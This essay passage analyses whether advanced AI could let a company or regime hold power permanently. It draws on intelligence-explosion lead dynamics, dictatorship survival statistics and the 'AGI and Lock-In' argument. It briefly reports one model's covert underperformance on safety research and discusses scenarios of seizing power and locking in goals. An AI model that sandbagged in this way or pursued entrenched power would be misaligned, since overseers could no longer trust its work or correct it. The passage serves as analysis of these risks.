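A lag in months doesn't show how much better the leader's AI is. That depends on how fast AI is improving:

difference in ability = speed of progress × lag

If AI improves at its usual speed, a company three months ahead has made three extra months of progress. If AI takes over AI research and makes it ten times faster, the same lead equals 30 months of ordinary progress, nearly as long as the whole period Raschka studied, from May 2024 to December 2026. This is why a small lead worries people who expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems in a rapid loop.

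The leader's rivals would speed up too. A company that automated its own research three months later might go through the same acceleration and stay three months behind. The gap in ability would stay large while progress was fast, then shrink as progress slowed. To make its lead last, the leader would have to use it before the gap shrank, for example by sabotaging its rivals, getting the government to ban them, buying up the chips they need, or seizing power.

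The leader might also not speed up much. A million AI researchers sharing the same data centres would spend much of their time waiting for chips to run experiments. Rivals can hire the leader's staff or train their own models on the output of its models. The leader could keep its best model private to prevent this copying, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. It might accept that loss if it expected superintelligence within months, but probably couldn't if it expected to need another $100 billion of computing power.

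The companies themselves take faster research seriously. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. If every leading company has the same plan, several might speed up at about the same time. There are also hints of faster progress. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, above both the previous record of 169 and what the earlier trend predicted. Bogaart and colleagues note that this is one data point and don't attribute it to AI doing research.

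### Why power might stay distributed

80,000 Hours takes seriously the possibility that none of this leads to extreme concentration. No country currently earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent, so anyone trying to dominate the world would have a long way to go. But computing power is far more concentrated than income, and if AI came to do most of the work, income might go to whoever holds that computing power.

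One reason for optimism is that AI's capabilities could level off. The intelligence explosion might never happen, or might end quickly enough for others to catch up. There is little sign of levelling off yet, as Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen faster since companies added reasoning to their models in late 2024. But computing power can't keep growing 2.5 times a year indefinitely. Capacity would increase almost a hundredfold in five years, and somebody would have to pay for it. The timing matters, because one group could get far enough ahead to exploit its lead before progress slows.

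There is better evidence that rivals catch up. In Raschka's comparison, several important open-weight models from developers in China and the United States trailed the best closed ones by two to six months. This is a good record over two and a half years, but it comes mostly from a period when people did the research, so it may not hold if AI takes over that work.

Existing powers would also resist. 80,000 Hours expects powerful people to "fight tooth and nail" to keep what they have, and most of them would lose if a rival took everything. The closest precedent is probably the atomic bomb. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, and it didn't use those four years to gain permanent rule over anyone. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders didn't try to conquer the world with them. An AI company's three-month lead looks small by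 comparison, although AI might help design its successor, which a bomb couldn't do.

This resistance could also concentrate power. A government that feared another country's AI might merge its own AI companies into a single project, the arrangement Forethought warns against. Fast progress may also give people little time to notice a danger and resist it.

Distributed AI is not always safe either. Open-weight models also give criminals powerful tools, as the attacks on Firefox show. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that wide access makes it unclear whether anyone can monitor dangerous capabilities effectively. A government could use a serious attack as a reason to restrict the best models to a few trusted organisations, and many people might support the restriction.

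At the end of 2026, a few companies and two countries have most of the strongest AI, but no single company or country has all of it. The argument for expecting a future monopoly depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research.

### How long "for good" is

Even a monopoly could end. Frantz and colleagues found that the average dictatorship had less than a 4 per cent chance of falling each year between 2001 and 2017. The table starts from 4 per cent and shows what would happen if AI reduced the risk, with the risk held constant from year to year.

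| Risk of falling each year | Time until half of regimes have fallen | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17 years | 1.7% | almost zero |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99% | 90% |

Cutting a regime's annual risk of falling from 4 to 1 per cent would be a disaster for its people, many of whom would never live under another government. But the regime would still almost certainly fall within 1,000 years. To rule permanently, it would have to reduce every source of danger to practically nothing, including those nobody has thought of.

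The risk of entrenched rule varies with the kind of regime. The political scientist Barbara Geddes found in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999) that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, personal dictatorships about 15 and single-party regimes about 23. No modern dictatorship has come near 1,000 years, but a few parties have ruled much longer than the average. Communists ruled Russia for 74 years, and the Chinese Communist Party has now ruled for 77.

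### How dictators lose power

Stead and Hobbs name five mechanisms that could make concentrated power hard to reverse. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who were forced out by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The last column matches each way these leaders lost power with the mechanism that would do most to prevent it.

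| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Mechanism that could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | Unitary leadership |
| Popular uprising | 32 | Human redundancy |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | Human redundancy |
| Assassination | 20 | Unitary leadership, in part |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | Entrenched superiority |

**Unitary leadership** means a ruler can act through loyal AI systems instead of a coalition of generals, spies and senior officials. This would have the largest effect, since insiders carried out about two thirds of the removals. But a ruler who automates most of his security forces still depends on the few people who remain. Preventing coups would protect the leader more than the regime, because officers who remove a dictator often keep the regime and put one of themselves in charge.

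**Human redundancy** is people's loss of leverage when the economy, the army and the courts no longer need them. It would mainly help a ruler against uprisings and public pressure, which account for about a fifth of the removals. Its importance may be growing, since protest has brought down a larger share of dictatorships in this century than in the last.

**Entrenched superiority** is a lead in AI that keeps reinforcing itself, so that no other country or company can challenge it. Foreign intervention removed only 16 of Svolik's leaders, but this understates how much other countries matter. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and according to Caplan, the example of richer, freer neighbours helped to soften Soviet and Chinese rule. A regime with a permanent lead would have no such neighbours. Open-weight models are only a short time behind the strongest models, which is evidence that nobody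 has such a lead now.

**Values lock-in**, as Stead and Hobbs describe it, would mean that values survive inside AI systems after leaders die and societies change their minds. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *When Dictators Die* (2016), looked at 79 dictators who died in office and found that the regime survived in roughly nine cases out of ten. Policy often does change, as it did under Khrushchev and Deng. Values lock-in would therefore do more to stop a regime from softening its policies than to stop it from falling.

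**Technological dependency** means that a society can't do without its AI systems, either because they have become essential or because the alternatives have disappeared. Such dependency has no clear counterpart in Svolik's list. It would make a system hard to remove but wouldn't determine who controls it, so a new ruler might take it over. Dependency weakens when alternatives exist. The Pentagon couldn't remove Claude at once, for example, but it made most of the move within months because it had other suppliers.

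### Whether AI could preserve a regime's goals indefinitely

The most ambitious argument for permanence comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any mental work that people can. They argue that it would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't claim that anyone is likely to do this. The argument runs roughly as follows:

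1. Computers can store a detailed description of someone's goals and copy it without any loss.
2. AI systems can also preserve a mind that understands those goals. Whenever a hard question comes up, the institution can restart the original version and ask it.
3. AI staff don't grow old. The institution can check them against the original and replace any that have changed, so its goals needn't drift as they would with new generations of people.
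4. If the institution has overwhelming economic and military power, no rival can overthrow it. If it keeps copies of itself in many places, no natural disaster is likely to destroy them all.

This goes further than Caplan's account, since the institution would no longer need a reliable heir. Such an institution also doesn't require a dictator. A large majority of the world's powers could agree to set it up, perhaps to enforce a peace treaty or protect human rights, and their descendants would be bound by it.

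The premise about storage is the strongest, because computers can preserve a founder's intentions more accurately than any church or royal family has. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a file, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of an error at a given point before the next check. If the computer accepts the majority version, it will go wrong only when at least two copies are damaged at that point, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, the chance falls to about one in 100 million.

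Keeping several copies protects against errors only if the errors are independent. Copying a bad instruction also copies its faults, and a flaw in the original mind would affect every judgement it made. AI staff that share a weakness could all fail at once, which is less likely in a government of people who disagree.

Interpretation is a harder problem, because a constitution can keep the same words for two centuries while judges change what they mean. Consulting the founder's original mind would avoid some of this, but that mind would know nothing about the intervening 1,000 years. Other AI systems would have to explain the new situation to it, and how they explained it could influence the answer. If the mind learned enough to judge for itself, its views might change.

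The third step assumes that people can make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it, and can check that it does. At present they can't, as GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research showed. Better alignment research may solve this, but making AI safe in this way would also make lock-in easier. If alignment fails, the result could still be permanent, but the goals that survived might not be those of the human rulers.

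The final premise, overwhelming power, again raises the question of whether the strongest AI will stay in few hands. Without such power, an institution that could never change its goals would have to compete with rivals that could change theirs. Finnveden and his co-authors explain well how a regime might keep a dominant position, but it would have to win that position first.

### Whether anyone could undo it

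*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a stricter test for such claims. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to get it back. A long period without recovery doesn't prove this, because people might still have the means to recover. Nor does handing decisions to AI, if people can still overrule the system, replace it or change the institutions that govern it.

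Governments can break up a company or block a merger, customers can change suppliers, and rivals are only a few months behind. Anyone who argues that a company could rule permanently has to explain how each of these remedies would fail, and current figures on chips and voting shares don't show that. Saying that the company will be too powerful isn't enough without explaining why courts, armies and competitors would let it become so.

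Stead and Hobbs's five mechanisms provide part of an answer, because each would weaken a different remedy. They would probably have to work together, because a ruler with a loyal robot army could still lose a war, and a country with an unbeatable lead in AI could still hold an election. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain more fully why nobody inside the institution would correct it, but mostly assume that nobody outside could.

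A ruler might also not want to make his goals permanent. Anyone who later gains control of a way to amend them could change them too, but if he destroys it, he can't fix mistakes he discovers later. The Chinese Communist Party abandoned much of Mao's economic programme within a few years of his death, and that flexibility is probably one reason it still governs China.
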